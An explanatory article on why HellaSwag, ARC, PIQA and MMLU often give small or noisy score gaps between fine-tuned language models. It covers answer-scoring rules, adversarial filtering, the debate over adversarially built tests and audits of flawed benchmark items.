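# Why HellaSwag, ARC, PIQA and MMLU often show only small or noisy differences between fine-tuned language models

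## What the four benchmarks ask and how a score is computed

HellaSwag, ARC, PIQA and MMLU are multiple-choice tests that researchers use to measure what a language model has learned from its training text. They cover, respectively, everyday sequences of events, school science, practical know-how with physical objects, and academic and professional knowledge. All four appeared between 2018 and 2020. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of items (questions with their answer options) on which the model's top-ranked option matches the answer key, which may itself contain mistakes.

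Researchers often use these benchmarks to compare models. Suppose a team fine-tunes two copies of a model on different datasets, and the first copy scores 82.0% on HellaSwag while the second scores 82.4%. The HellaSwag set that researchers normally report has 10,042 items, so the gap of 0.4 percentage points is a net difference of about 40 items. Whether that is enough to conclude that the second dataset is better depends first on what the items are and how researchers get a choice from a language model.

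### Base models, fine-tuning and data curation

Developers train a language model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model. The model processes a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and each training step adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a much smaller dataset, often instructions paired with responses.

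Data curation means choosing, filtering or mixing the training data, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. For pretraining, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes trial runs on smaller models in which half the data came from an established mixture and half from the new source being tested. For fine-tuning, *MADS* (2026) selects subsets of instruction data such as Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of 52,002 instructions with responses written by GPT-4, and tests the resulting models on benchmarks including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. The natural comparison is a random baseline, a model trained on a randomly chosen subset of the same size, because a selection method that does no better has only made the dataset smaller.

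### The items

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) pairs short passages from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, with four possible continuations each. One is the real next text. A language model wrote the other three, called distractors, and a procedure called adversarial filtering repeatedly replaced those that a model easily detected as wrong. In one item, a bearded man talks to the camera and pulls faces. In the correct ending he lifts a razor and starts to shave, while in one distractor he is eating on a ladder. On a sample of a few hundred items, the majority vote of five crowd workers was correct 95.6% of the time. The answers to the official test set are not public, so, as Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, researchers commonly use the validation set instead.

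ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of 7,787 science questions from school examinations for grades 3 to 9. It has two parts with separate scores. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, ran two simple programs on every question. One searched a large collection of web text for a sentence that stated the answer, and the other measured how often the words of the question and of each option occur close together. ARC-Challenge holds the 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong, and ARC-Easy holds the other 5,197. A question about which property of air a barometer measures went into ARC-Easy, because plenty of web sentences link barometers with pressure. A question about which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking went into ARC-Challenge, because the correct answer is luster but "mineral" occurs unusually often near the wrong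 option, "hardness". The label "Challenge" is a poor guide to how hard a question is for pupils, since the mix of school grades is almost the same in both parts. Clark and colleagues report no human score for either part.

PIQA, short for Physical Interaction: Question Answering, pairs a practical goal with two solutions, one correct and one incorrect. For the goal of making an outdoor pillow, one solution is to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band, and the other is to do the same with a tin can. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019), in *PIQA*, had annotators write both the correct and the incorrect solution, and in roughly 60% of items the two differ by only one or two words. A majority vote among annotators who had passed a qualifying round reached 94.9% on the validation set. Researchers normally report validation scores here too. Because there are two options, random guessing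 scores 50%, so the range between chance and a perfect score is 50 points, compared with about 75 on the other tests.

MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, is the broadest of the four benchmarks. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions from freely available practice exams and similar sources. One easy question is how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100 (the answer is 76, and 75 is a tempting wrong option). A hard one is which damaged blood vessel explains a surgical patient's laboratory results. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the scores of strong candidates on the underlying exams and educated guesses where no such scores existed.

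| Benchmark | Options | Items normally reported | Items per point | Chance level | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | 10,042 (validation) | 100 | 25% | 95.6% |
| ARC-Easy | usually 4 | 2,376 (test) | 24 | 25% | none reported |
| ARC-Challenge | usually 4 | 1,172 (test) | 12 | 25% | none reported |
| PIQA | 2 | 1,838 (validation) | 18 | 50% | 94.9% |
| MMLU | 4 | 14,042 (test) | 140 | 25% | 34.5% (crowd workers); 89.8% (experts, estimated) |

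The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing. A few ARC questions have three or five options instead of four, so ARC's chance level is 25.02%. The original MMLU paper lists 14,079 test questions, while later work lists 14,042.

The sizes in the table are conventional, but some papers use others. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests, uses a fixed sample of 1,000 items from HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and PIQA to save computation. *TuringLLM* (2026) reports its ARC-Challenge score on the development split, which has 295 questions, so one percentage point is about three questions.

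### How a language model "answers"

Before testing their models, Zellers et al. (HellaSwag) and Bisk et al. (PIQA) fine-tuned them on thousands of training examples from the benchmark itself. Hendrycks et al. designed MMLU to test models without this fine-tuning, and base-model evaluations now commonly run all four benchmarks that way. The prompt may begin with a few solved examples, typically five for MMLU, which show the format without changing the model.

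A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, so an evaluation program can rank the answer options without having the model generate any text. There are two common ways to do this.

In letter scoring, the prompt contains the question and all the options, labelled A to D, and ends with "Answer:". The program compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token and picks the most probable one. Gu and colleagues call this the multiple-choice formulation. Researchers usually run MMLU this way, as in *Project Greenhouse* (2026).

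In full-answer scoring, which papers call the cloze format, the prompt contains the question alone. The program appends each option in turn and computes how probable the model finds that text. For an option a made up of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, after a question q, the score is a sum of logarithms:

ln P(a | q) = ln P(t₁ | q) + ln P(t₂ | q, t₁) + …

Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and closer to zero means more probable. The options never appear together in the prompt. ARC and HellaSwag usually use this format, as the evaluation details in *Write Back the Δ* (2026) show.

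Every extra token adds another negative number to the sum, so long answers tend to lose to short ones whatever their content. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing the sum by the number of characters in the option (some programs use the number of tokens). Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the same option gets with no question in front of it, so that an option is not penalised merely for unusual wording. Gu and colleagues use this second correction for ARC-Challenge, where the correct answer may be "whirlpool bath" even though "bathtub" is a likelier phrase. They divide by characters for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA and the full-answer version of MMLU.

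### One item under three rules

Clark and colleagues include an ARC-Challenge question about why steam can cook food. The example below uses their answer options with invented log-probabilities. Bold marks the highest value under each rule.

| Option | Letter scoring | Full-answer scoring | Characters | Full-answer score per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Steam does work on objects | **−1.2** | −16.9 | 26 | −0.65 |
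| B. Steam is a form of water | −1.6 | **−12.0** | 24 | −0.50 |
| C. Steam can transfer heat to cooler objects (key) | −1.3 | −16.4 | 41 | **−0.40** |
| D. Steam is able to move through small spaces | −1.5 | −23.1 | 42 | −0.55 |

Letter scoring narrowly selects A. The four letters have probabilities of roughly 30%, 20%, 27% and 22%, which is close to what a model would produce if it had not learned to connect letters with options. Full-answer scoring selects B, a short and very ordinary sentence. Dividing by length selects C, the correct answer. The model is the same in every column. The choice of rule also matters a good deal on real tests. Gu and colleagues cite published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 3 8B of 60.2% under full-answer scoring and 78.6% under letter scoring.

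Neither format suits every model, so Gu and colleagues recommend running both and reporting the better result, as *OPEN-1B* (2026) does for its small open model. A third approach, used in *TuringLLM*, is to let the model write out its choice and have a program extract it. This works best with models that reliably produce the expected format, and many small base models don't.

Whichever rule applies, accuracy records only which option ranks first, not how far it is ahead. The margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of its strongest distractor. In the full-answer column, it is −16.4 minus −12.0, or −4.4. Suppose a better dataset raised the correct answer's log-probability from −16.4 to −12.1. The model would then assign that answer about seventy times as much probability as before, but the item would still score zero. A further rise of 0.2 would change the score to one.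 Similarly, a model can lose most of a large margin on an easy item with no effect on its score. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, make this point about models early in pretraining, when steady progress on an item doesn't raise its score until the correct answer overtakes the others. The point also applies to two fine-tuned copies of one model, whose probabilities may have moved apart on thousands of items while the top option changed on comparatively few.

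### Who still uses these tests

Developers of the strongest finished models have largely moved to harder tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, compares flagship models on tests such as MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question. The four older tests are still common in reports on base models. *Motif 3* (2026) lists MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and PIQA among its pretraining results, and *No Second Run* (2026) compares seven base models on both parts of ARC, with Challenge scores from the mid-80s to the high 90s.

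They matter more in experiments on training data. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) observe in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* that researchers originally built such benchmarks to support claims about the abilities of fully trained models and now also use them extensively to decide between training choices. According to Qian and colleagues, researchers typically train a small model on each candidate dataset and adopt the dataset whose model scores best. *RegMix-D* (2026), a study of how to mix pretraining sources, compares its mixtures on HellaSwag, PIQA and both parts of ARC, and its four highest HellaSwag scores lie between 45.2% and 45.7%. Work on fine-tuning data produces similar gaps. In *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026), three ways of choosing which tokens a 3-billion-parameter model trains on gave ARC-Challenge scores of 40.9%, 41.3% and 41.6%, and the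 highest score came from choosing tokens at random.

Other researchers run the tests hoping to see no difference. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which studies whether pretraining data can instil desired behaviour in a model, uses all four to check general capabilities. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses them the same way after training that shifts a model's opinions.

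Both uses require some idea of how large a gap must be to be meaningful, but Madaan and colleagues found that major release papers and leaderboards rarely report statistical significance. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a report on a very small model, is more careful than most. It uses the complete ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA sets, but does not claim significance for small score differences because each model was trained and evaluated only once.

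## How the questions were written and filtered

The wrong answers in multiple-choice tests tend to contain clues, called annotation artifacts, because people who write hundreds of them fall into habits of length and wording. A model trained on enough items by the same writers can learn these habits and pick the right option without using the question. Concern about these artifacts shaped HellaSwag and PIQA, and a related concern, that simple search programs could pass school exams, shaped ARC. MMLU relied on the difficulty of real exams instead. These choices determined how hard each test was for the models of its day, but they may not make a test better at telling two similar models apart.

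### Adversarial filtering

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced adversarial filtering to build the predecessor of HellaSwag, a set of 113,000 items about what happens next in a video. Each item starts from two consecutive captions. The first caption and the subject of the second form the context, the rest of the second caption is the correct ending, and a language model supplies the wrong endings. The procedure has six steps:

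1. For each context, the language model generates many candidate endings (1,023 in SWAG). A small number of them, nine in SWAG, serve as the current distractors.
2. The program splits the items at random into a training part (80%) and a held-out part (20%).
3. It trains a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. On the held-out part, it looks for easy distractors, meaning those that the classifier scores below the real ending. It swaps some of them (two per item in SWAG) for unused candidates that get a higher score.
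5. It makes a new random split and repeats the process until the classifier's held-out accuracy stops falling.
6. People read the surviving endings and remove those that seem plausible.

The held-out part matters because a classifier can simply memorise its training items. The filter needs to know whether clues learned from some items carry over to others. In the SWAG paper, Zellers and colleagues express this as an average error. For a dataset D of N items and a type of classifier f,

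I(D, f) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(f trained on D without item i; item i)

where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier's prediction is. If I is high, training on all the other items doesn't help with the one left out, and D is adversarial for f. The six steps are a practical way of pushing I up. Since f appears in the definition, a dataset is only ever adversarial relative to some model or family of models.

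For SWAG, the filtering model f combined four small networks that used only stylistic features of an ending: its length and how predictable its words were, the average of its word embeddings, its short word sequences, and its pattern of common words and parts of speech. During filtering, their combined accuracy fell from about 60% to close to random chance. Humans scored 88% on the finished items, while the best models of the time scored below 60%.

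### Why SWAG failed

The gap closed within months, when BERT, a pretrained language model that Google released in 2018, reached 86.7% after fine-tuning on SWAG's training items. In the HellaSwag paper, Zellers and colleagues trained and tested BERT on altered versions of the items to find out how it scored so high. Given only the four endings, without the context, BERT still scored 74.8%. When the context was kept but the words in each ending were shuffled, its score fell by less than ten points. With no context and shuffled words, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier models had scored on intact items.

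Nobody can work out what happens next from four scrambled endings and no beginning, so BERT must have been using something else, probably the style of the generated text. It needed about 16,000 training examples to approach human accuracy, which fits this explanation. Zellers and colleagues concluded that BERT had quickly learned one dataset's surface features and that the underlying task remained unsolved.

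The HellaSwag paper also tested which part of SWAG's procedure was to blame by running the filter again with BERT-Large, a larger version of BERT, as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's original generator, a small network of an older type, BERT's accuracy stalled at roughly 75%, so a stronger classifier alone would not have fixed SWAG. A filter can only choose among the endings it has, and this generator's endings were too easy to recognise. On endings from GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%.

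### Building HellaSwag

HellaSwag therefore used GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the classifier, and added passages from WikiHow to the video captions. Filtering reduced BERT's accuracy to 35% on one-sentence WikiHow endings, about 40% on two-sentence endings and about 50% on three-sentence endings. Longer endings give both the classifier and human readers more evidence. HellaSwag uses two sentences as a compromise, in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", where people find the generated endings absurd but the classifier often does not detect them.

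Length mattered because GPT had more chances to make a visible mistake in a longer ending, and WikiHow endings average 41 tokens while caption endings average 13. Straight after filtering, humans scored 93.5% on the WikiHow items but only 60% on the captions, where many of the "wrong" endings were reasonable. Over several rounds, crowd workers then saw the true ending among five generated ones, and the builders replaced the generated endings that workers found realistic. The final dataset contains the 25,000 caption items and 45,000 WikiHow items with the best human agreement.

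This human check raised both humans' and BERT's accuracy. On the finished test set, humans scored 95.6%, while BERT-Large scored 47.3% after it was fine-tuned on HellaSwag's training items. Every other model tested scored lower, including GPT at 41.7%.

### AFLite and PIQA

Human annotators wrote PIQA's distractors. Bisk and colleagues showed them a page from instructables.com, a website of craft and repair instructions, to get them past the obvious uses of objects like forks and hammers. They then asked for a "trick" (the distractor) to go with each working solution. Other annotators checked the items, and the researchers dropped those with low agreement, many of which required specialist knowledge such as woodworking terms.

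They then ran AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, which Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, had developed for a benchmark on resolving pronouns. AFLite deletes whole items and leaves the wording of the others alone, so it needs no generator. It also avoids retraining a large model in every round. For WinoGrande, its inventors first fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 items that they then discarded. They used it to turn each of the remaining 47,000 items into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. In each round, the program trained 64 simple linear classifiers on random subsets of 10,000 embeddings and had them predict the answers to the rest. Every item e received a score:

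score(e) = correct predictions for e ÷ all predictions for e

In each round, the program removed up to 500 of the highest-scoring items that scored at least 0.75. It stopped when fewer than 500 items qualified, which left 12,282 of the 47,000 items.

In one deleted pair of items, a monkey loves some balls and ignores some blocks because it finds "them" exciting in one item and dull in the other. The positive word goes with the thing the monkey loves and the negative word with the thing it ignores, so matching the tone of the words is enough to answer both. Sakaguchi and colleagues point out that a check on individual words would miss this pattern, which depends on how the parts of the sentence relate.

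Bisk and colleagues filtered PIQA using embeddings from a BERT-Large model fine-tuned on 5,000 of the items. On the finished test, BERT-Large scored 66.8%, GPT 69.2% and RoBERTa 77.1%. GPT has about a third as many parameters as BERT-Large, and BERT beat it on most other benchmarks. Bisk and colleagues did not find BERT's last place surprising, because they had made the dataset adversarial to it. BERT's lower score is therefore weak evidence that GPT knew more about physical objects.

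### ARC-Challenge and MMLU

The rule that divides ARC is much simpler: a question belongs to the Challenge set if the search program and the word-association program both missed it. Clark and colleagues ran no repeated rounds and left the options unchanged. The word-association program used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two phrases x and y occur within ten words of each other with how often they would do so by chance:

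PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

It averaged this value over all pairs of phrases from the question and an option, and chose the option with the highest average.

The two programs naturally score close to zero on ARC-Challenge (1.0% and 2.0%, rather than exactly zero, because ties earn partial credit). When Clark and colleagues gave the same search program a different collection of text, its Challenge score rose from 1.0% to 20.3%, not far below chance, and its Easy score fell from 74.5% to 62.6%. So whether a question counts as a "Challenge" depends partly on which web pages the program searched. It also depends partly on luck, since two programs guessing independently on a four-option question would both miss it 56% of the time. Both programs can also miss a question because its answer key is wrong.

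None of the other systems that the builders tried did significantly better than guessing on ARC's Challenge set, although most scored between 50% and 61% on the Easy set. This gap is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks because, as the builders explain, nearly all of those systems began with a similar search for sentences and so shared the weakness that defined the Challenge set.

MMLU had no such filter. Students collected its 15,908 questions, which include practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination, as well as material for university courses and readers of Oxford University Press books. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the difficulty to come from the subjects themselves. They argued that HellaSwag and PIQA test abilities that almost every child has, and noted in 2020 that models were already approaching human accuracy on both.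 On MMLU, the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to 25% and the largest scored 43.9%.

MMLU covers so many subjects that a gain in one of them can barely change the overall score. Some subjects have only about 100 of the roughly 14,000 test questions. If new training data raised a model's accuracy in one such subject by ten points, the overall score would rise by about 0.07 points.

### Does difficulty for the filter help to separate later models?

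A test can distinguish two models only by the items that one answers correctly and the other does not. A filter instead keeps items that a particular model got wrong. Suppose a filter leaves 100 items, and years later two fine-tuned copies of a much stronger model both answer 85 of them correctly and both miss nine. The copies can differ on at most six items, even though the model used for filtering got all 100 wrong.

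Still, filtering can widen the gaps between models. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used three filter models of increasing strength: ESIM (an older network), BERT and RoBERTa. They then trained and tested models on what remained.

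| Filter model | BERT | RoBERTa | Gap in points | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 92.6% | 1.3 | 88.1% |
| ESIM | 74.7% | 78.9% | 4.2 | 82.3% |
| BERT | 61.8% | 71.4% | 9.6 | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 62.6% | 5.6 | 77.8% |

Smaller training sets explain little of the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on a random sample as small as the set left by the strictest filter. RoBERTa stays ahead of BERT in every row, and each filter enlarges its lead by an amount that depends heavily on the filter. The lead is largest when BERT does the filtering and smaller when RoBERTa does, as one would expect if each filter lowers its own model's score the most. A gap on a filtered test is therefore a poor measure of how much better one model is in general.

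HellaSwag, too, separated models well for a while. In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) examined 29 datasets using the answers of 18 pretrained models. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. HellaSwag was one of the three datasets best suited to distinguishing the strongest models of that time, while SNLI seemed saturated. This supports HellaSwag's design, but the models in the study had different architectures and pretraining, so they differed far more than two fine-tuned copies of one base model do.

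Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this inference most directly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took four datasets not yet filtered against a model and used each of 18 models in turn as the AFLite filter. They filtered only the evaluation items and trained the models on the full training sets, so any change in the ranking came from the choice of test items. Using stronger models as filters made the tests harder for almost every model, as intended, but the ranking of the models also changed from one filter to the next.

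The effect was strongest on SNLI and on MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. With strong filters, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, where guessing would give 33%. Most had scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI items. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering may produce tests that are unreliable for comparing models, or that it may simply leave so many very hard items that models guess on most of them, in which case a few lucky answers can move a model several places in the ranking. The effect was weaker on the study's two multiple-choice datasets, which resemble HellaSwag and PIQA more closely. Scores there stayed well above chance, and stronger models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order.

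When a model was used to filter the questions it was tested on, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. This confirms on a larger scale what happened to BERT on PIQA. The effect matters less when comparing two fine-tuned copies of the same base model, because both are at the same disadvantage.

Another of their findings does matter for such copies. Five people had labelled each item in SNLI and MNLI, and the stronger the filter, the less they agreed about the items that survived. These items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which. If two models agree on all the clear items, any difference in their scores comes from the doubtful ones. HellaSwag has some protection because people checked its endings after filtering, but later audits still found many flawed items.

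### How the filters aged

The 2019 HellaSwag paper tried to estimate how hard the benchmark would be for future models. On WikiHow items filtered with BERT-Base, BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters, scored 63%, so using a larger model of the same family helped but did not solve the test. The paper also extrapolated the trend in accuracy against computing power. It estimated that human-level accuracy would take a billion hours of pretraining on one graphics processor, more than 100,000 years, unless algorithms or hardware improved. But only a year later, Hendrycks and colleagues described models as close to human level on HellaSwag.

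HellaSwag's filter was meant to stop a fine-tuned classifier from learning GPT's style, but evaluations of base models now usually skip that fine-tuning and compare the probabilities of the four endings directly. A modern language model will tend to assign a low probability to an incoherent ending that GPT wrote in 2019, whether or not BERT could detect it. Chizhov and colleagues note that even a grammatical error in a distractor can make an item easier in this way. They also point out that the builders set HellaSwag's difficulty against models that mostly worked like BERT, and that this difficulty may not carry over to generative models.

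ARC-Challenge has also become easier for newer models. The search programs of 2018 answered its questions incorrectly, but the base models in *No Second Run* answer most of them correctly.

### The dispute over adversarially built tests

The HellaSwag paper says that benchmarks "must evolve together with the evolving state-of-the-art". It proposes that once models solve HellaSwag, someone should collect a new dataset in the same format with the best generator and classifier available. The field will have solved the task only when this is no longer possible. On this view, SWAG, the earlier dataset, was also expected to be solved and replaced.

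In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) agree that ordinary benchmarks had become too easy and contained too many shortcuts, but they argue that collecting items on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. One of their objections is that this method rewards a model for making different mistakes from the filter model, even if it doesn't make fewer. Suppose the filter model misses 100 of 1,000 questions, and those 100 become the test. A new model that misses 100 of the other 900 instead would get a perfect score, even though it is no more accurate on the full 1,000. Similarly, fine-tuning on a curated dataset could raise a model's score on the surviving items while lowering its accuracy on the kind that the filter removed. ARC users can check for this on the Easy set, which was published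 along with the Challenge set, but PIQA users can't, because they have only the items that AFLite kept.

Bowman and Dahl also object that filtering can remove whole skills from a test because the filter model has already mastered them, even when the task requires those skills. A later model that lost one of these skills would not score lower as a result. This seems a serious problem for anyone who uses such a benchmark to check that fine-tuning has done no damage.

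Le Bras and colleagues, who defend AFLite, concede that it may delete items that are easy but contain no shortcuts. In their results, human accuracy on SNLI falls by ten points under the strictest filter. They argue that model accuracy falls far more, and that training on the filtered data helps models on other tests. On one set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, RoBERTa scored 94.1% after training on filtered SNLI data and 56.6% after training on a random sample of the same size. This is good evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts from training data, but it doesn't address Phang and colleagues' objection to using filtered items to rank models.

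HellaSwag's builders proposed making a new version for each generation of models. This has become harder because the method needs a generator that often writes nonsense that classifiers fail to notice, and generators have become much better since 2019. Researchers also still use the original HellaSwag, so comparisons of training data in 2026 depend on endings that GPT wrote and BERT failed to detect.

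Filtering remains common in newer tests. According to *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026), recent benchmarks drop candidate questions that a certain number of models in a panel answer correctly. Phang and colleagues had suggested that a varied panel might reduce the bias against any single model, but they warned that it would not solve the problem of items on which people disagree. Bowman and Dahl would rather keep conventional test sets, with more careful labels and many more items. They estimate that 500,000 items with ten annotators each would cost over a million dollars, even for a relatively simple task.

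## Audits of the questions and the ceiling on scores

When Phang and colleagues filtered test sets with strong models, they could not tell whether the remaining items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Telling these apart requires rereading the items, which several teams have now done for the four benchmarks, using either human annotators or language models. Their estimates of the share of flawed items range from 6% to 100%, largely because they count different things as flaws. A typo in a distractor and a wrong answer key are both flaws, but only the wrong key causes a correct answer to be marked wrong.

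### Flawed items in HellaSwag

Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, produced an early and often-repeated estimate of HellaSwag's error rate. Its workers read 300 random validation items and found errors in 107 of them (36%). They counted an item as flawed if another ending seemed at least as good as the one marked correct, or if a reader could rule out a wrong ending without seeing the context. In one example, men are playing lacrosse in a large green field. In the ending marked correct, they run "side to side of the ield" [sic], while in one of the wrong endings they "are in a field running around playing lacrosse". Surge AI has an interest in finding fault with public datasets, but anyone can check examples like this one.

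In *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), Chizhov, Nee and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet label all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's validation set. They first told the model which ending the answer key marked as correct.

| Problem according to Claude | All items | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors or typos in the context | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Grammar errors or typos in the keyed ending | 6.1% | 11.7% | 3.4% |
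| At least one nonsensical distractor | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| Another ending is just as good | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| All four endings are implausible | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Another ending is better than the keyed one | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

Claude found only 4.9% of items free of problems with grammar or sense. This figure overstates the problem, because HellaSwag's builders wanted distractors that people find absurd. The highest figure needs similar caution. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check samples from 12 benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions. Every HellaSwag item in the sample broke at least two rules, but HellaSwag items are passages with missing endings, which the rules were not designed for. Only the last three rows bear on scoring, and their figures are much worse for the video captions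 than for WikiHow.

### Answering without the context

Chizhov and colleagues also removed the context and tested ten models, eight with between 1 and 2 billion parameters and two with 32 billion. On average, 68% of the answers stayed the same. Replacing the context with "Lorem ipsum" filler text gave similar results for the small models. For about 18% of the items, all ten models chose the correct answer without the context.

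The 68% figure includes both right and wrong answers. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, gave the right answer both with and without the context on 43% of items, and the same wrong answer both times on 26%. It was right only with the context on another 19%, and only without it on 4%. Its accuracy was therefore 62% with the context and 47% without it, compared with 25% for guessing. The context helps, but a model can score well above chance by choosing the ending that reads best on its own.

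Qwen 2.5 32B, a much larger model from Alibaba, scored 84% with the context and 62% without it. It led Llama 3.2 1B by 22 points on the real test and by 15 points on the test without contexts, so much of its lead may reflect a better sense of which text is well formed rather than a better grasp of what happens next. The length of the endings also affects scores. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the ending marked correct was the longest of the four and 59% when a distractor was.

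Balepur and colleagues argue that when a model answers correctly without the question, the item isn't always bad. If the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. But it might also infer that the question is probably about recycling, which takes some of the knowledge the item is meant to test. To separate these cases, they had three strong models answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose correctly while guessing a different question. By this standard, 31% of HellaSwag items and 12% of MMLU items have shortcuts. But inferring the question from the set of options doesn't explain most of Chizhov and colleagues' results, because there the models scored each ending without seeing the others.

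### Does cleaning HellaSwag change the rankings?

Chizhov and colleagues released a cleaned subset of HellaSwag called GoldenSwag. They removed items with faulty grammar, disputed answer keys, more than one good ending, or endings of very uneven length. They then removed items that at least seven of the ten models had answered without the context. Only 1,525 items remained, 98.2% of them from WikiHow.

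The larger models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag and the smaller ones scored lower, so cleaning widened the gap between them. This doesn't show whether cleaning would change the ranking of models of similar size, which is what matters when comparing training data. Without the context, the smaller models scored below chance on GoldenSwag, partly because the cleaning had removed the items that these same models could guess.

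In an independent check, Balepur and colleagues found that the share of items with several correct answers fell from 18% in HellaSwag to 4% in GoldenSwag, but the share with grammatical mismatches between context and endings rose from 68% to 79%. The average accuracy of ten models rose from 78% to 84%. GoldenSwag is also smaller. One percentage point is about 15 items, compared with 100 on HellaSwag, so a chance difference on a few items changes the score much more.

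### Errors in MMLU

The most careful audit is MMLU-Redux. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 human experts check 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, tracing questions to their original source where they could. After weighting the subjects by size, they estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are flawed:

- 2.47% have an unclear question, for example one that refers to an equation that isn't there.
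- 1.54% have more than one correct answer.
- 1.42% have the wrong key.
- 0.62% have no correct answer among the options.
- 0.44% have unclear options, often because a program split the text in the wrong place.

The errors are spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 sampled questions were flawed and 33 had the wrong answer key. Logical fallacies had 26 flawed questions, college chemistry 25, professional law 18 and human sexuality 17. Nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, had none. Virology has only 166 questions in total, while professional law has 1,534. If the sample is representative, professional law contains about 276 flawed questions, roughly 30% of all those in MMLU.

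Gema and colleagues report that removing the flawed questions changes model rankings in the worst-affected subjects. In their most striking example, the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th to first in virology. But only 43 virology questions remained after the check, and the ten models in the comparison answered between 37 and 40 of them correctly. Four models shared first place, and the three in fifth place were one question behind. The original scores were almost as close, with the first-placed model at 60% and the 16th at 57%, so neither ranking is much evidence of which model knows more virology.

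Flawed questions can't explain another of their examples. GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% on all 131 questions to 43% on the 83 sound ones. That would mean about 47 wrong answers on the sound questions, when it gave only about 12 on the whole subject. Something else must have differed between the two sets of results, perhaps the way a program read the model's answers. The error rates in MMLU-Redux are well founded, since they come from experts whose agreement ranged from good to near perfect in the five subjects where Gema and colleagues measured it. The evidence that these errors change how models rank is much weaker.

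The study also gives reason for caution about audits by language models. Gema and colleagues asked four models to find the flawed questions. Claude 3 Opus found 84% of them when it could consult retrieved web passages, but it also flagged many sound ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which labelled HellaSwag, is newer and had an easier task, but its percentages are still estimates.

### ARC and PIQA

The evidence on ARC and PIQA is thinner. *BenchMarker* includes both, and found fewer writing errors in benchmarks taken from student exams, such as ARC and MMLU, than in those written by crowd workers or programs, such as PIQA and HellaSwag. The flaws seem to lower scores only slightly on either test. Ten models averaged 86% on ARC items that broke two or more rules and 89% on the rest. On PIQA the averages were 90% and 93%. The labels for these flaws are imperfect. *BenchMarker* used the best-performing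 model for each of the 19 rules, but even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate single judge it tested on such benchmarks, agreed with human annotators on only 82% of decisions about writing errors.

Across all 12 benchmarks, removing the items with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two places in the rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and GPT-5 dropped from first to second. The rank correlation with the full set was 0.927, compared with 0.986 when the same number of items was removed at random, so the flaws have some effect on rankings. Balepur and colleagues speculate that the effect would be stronger between models of similar ability, such as checkpoints of one model, but they didn't test this.

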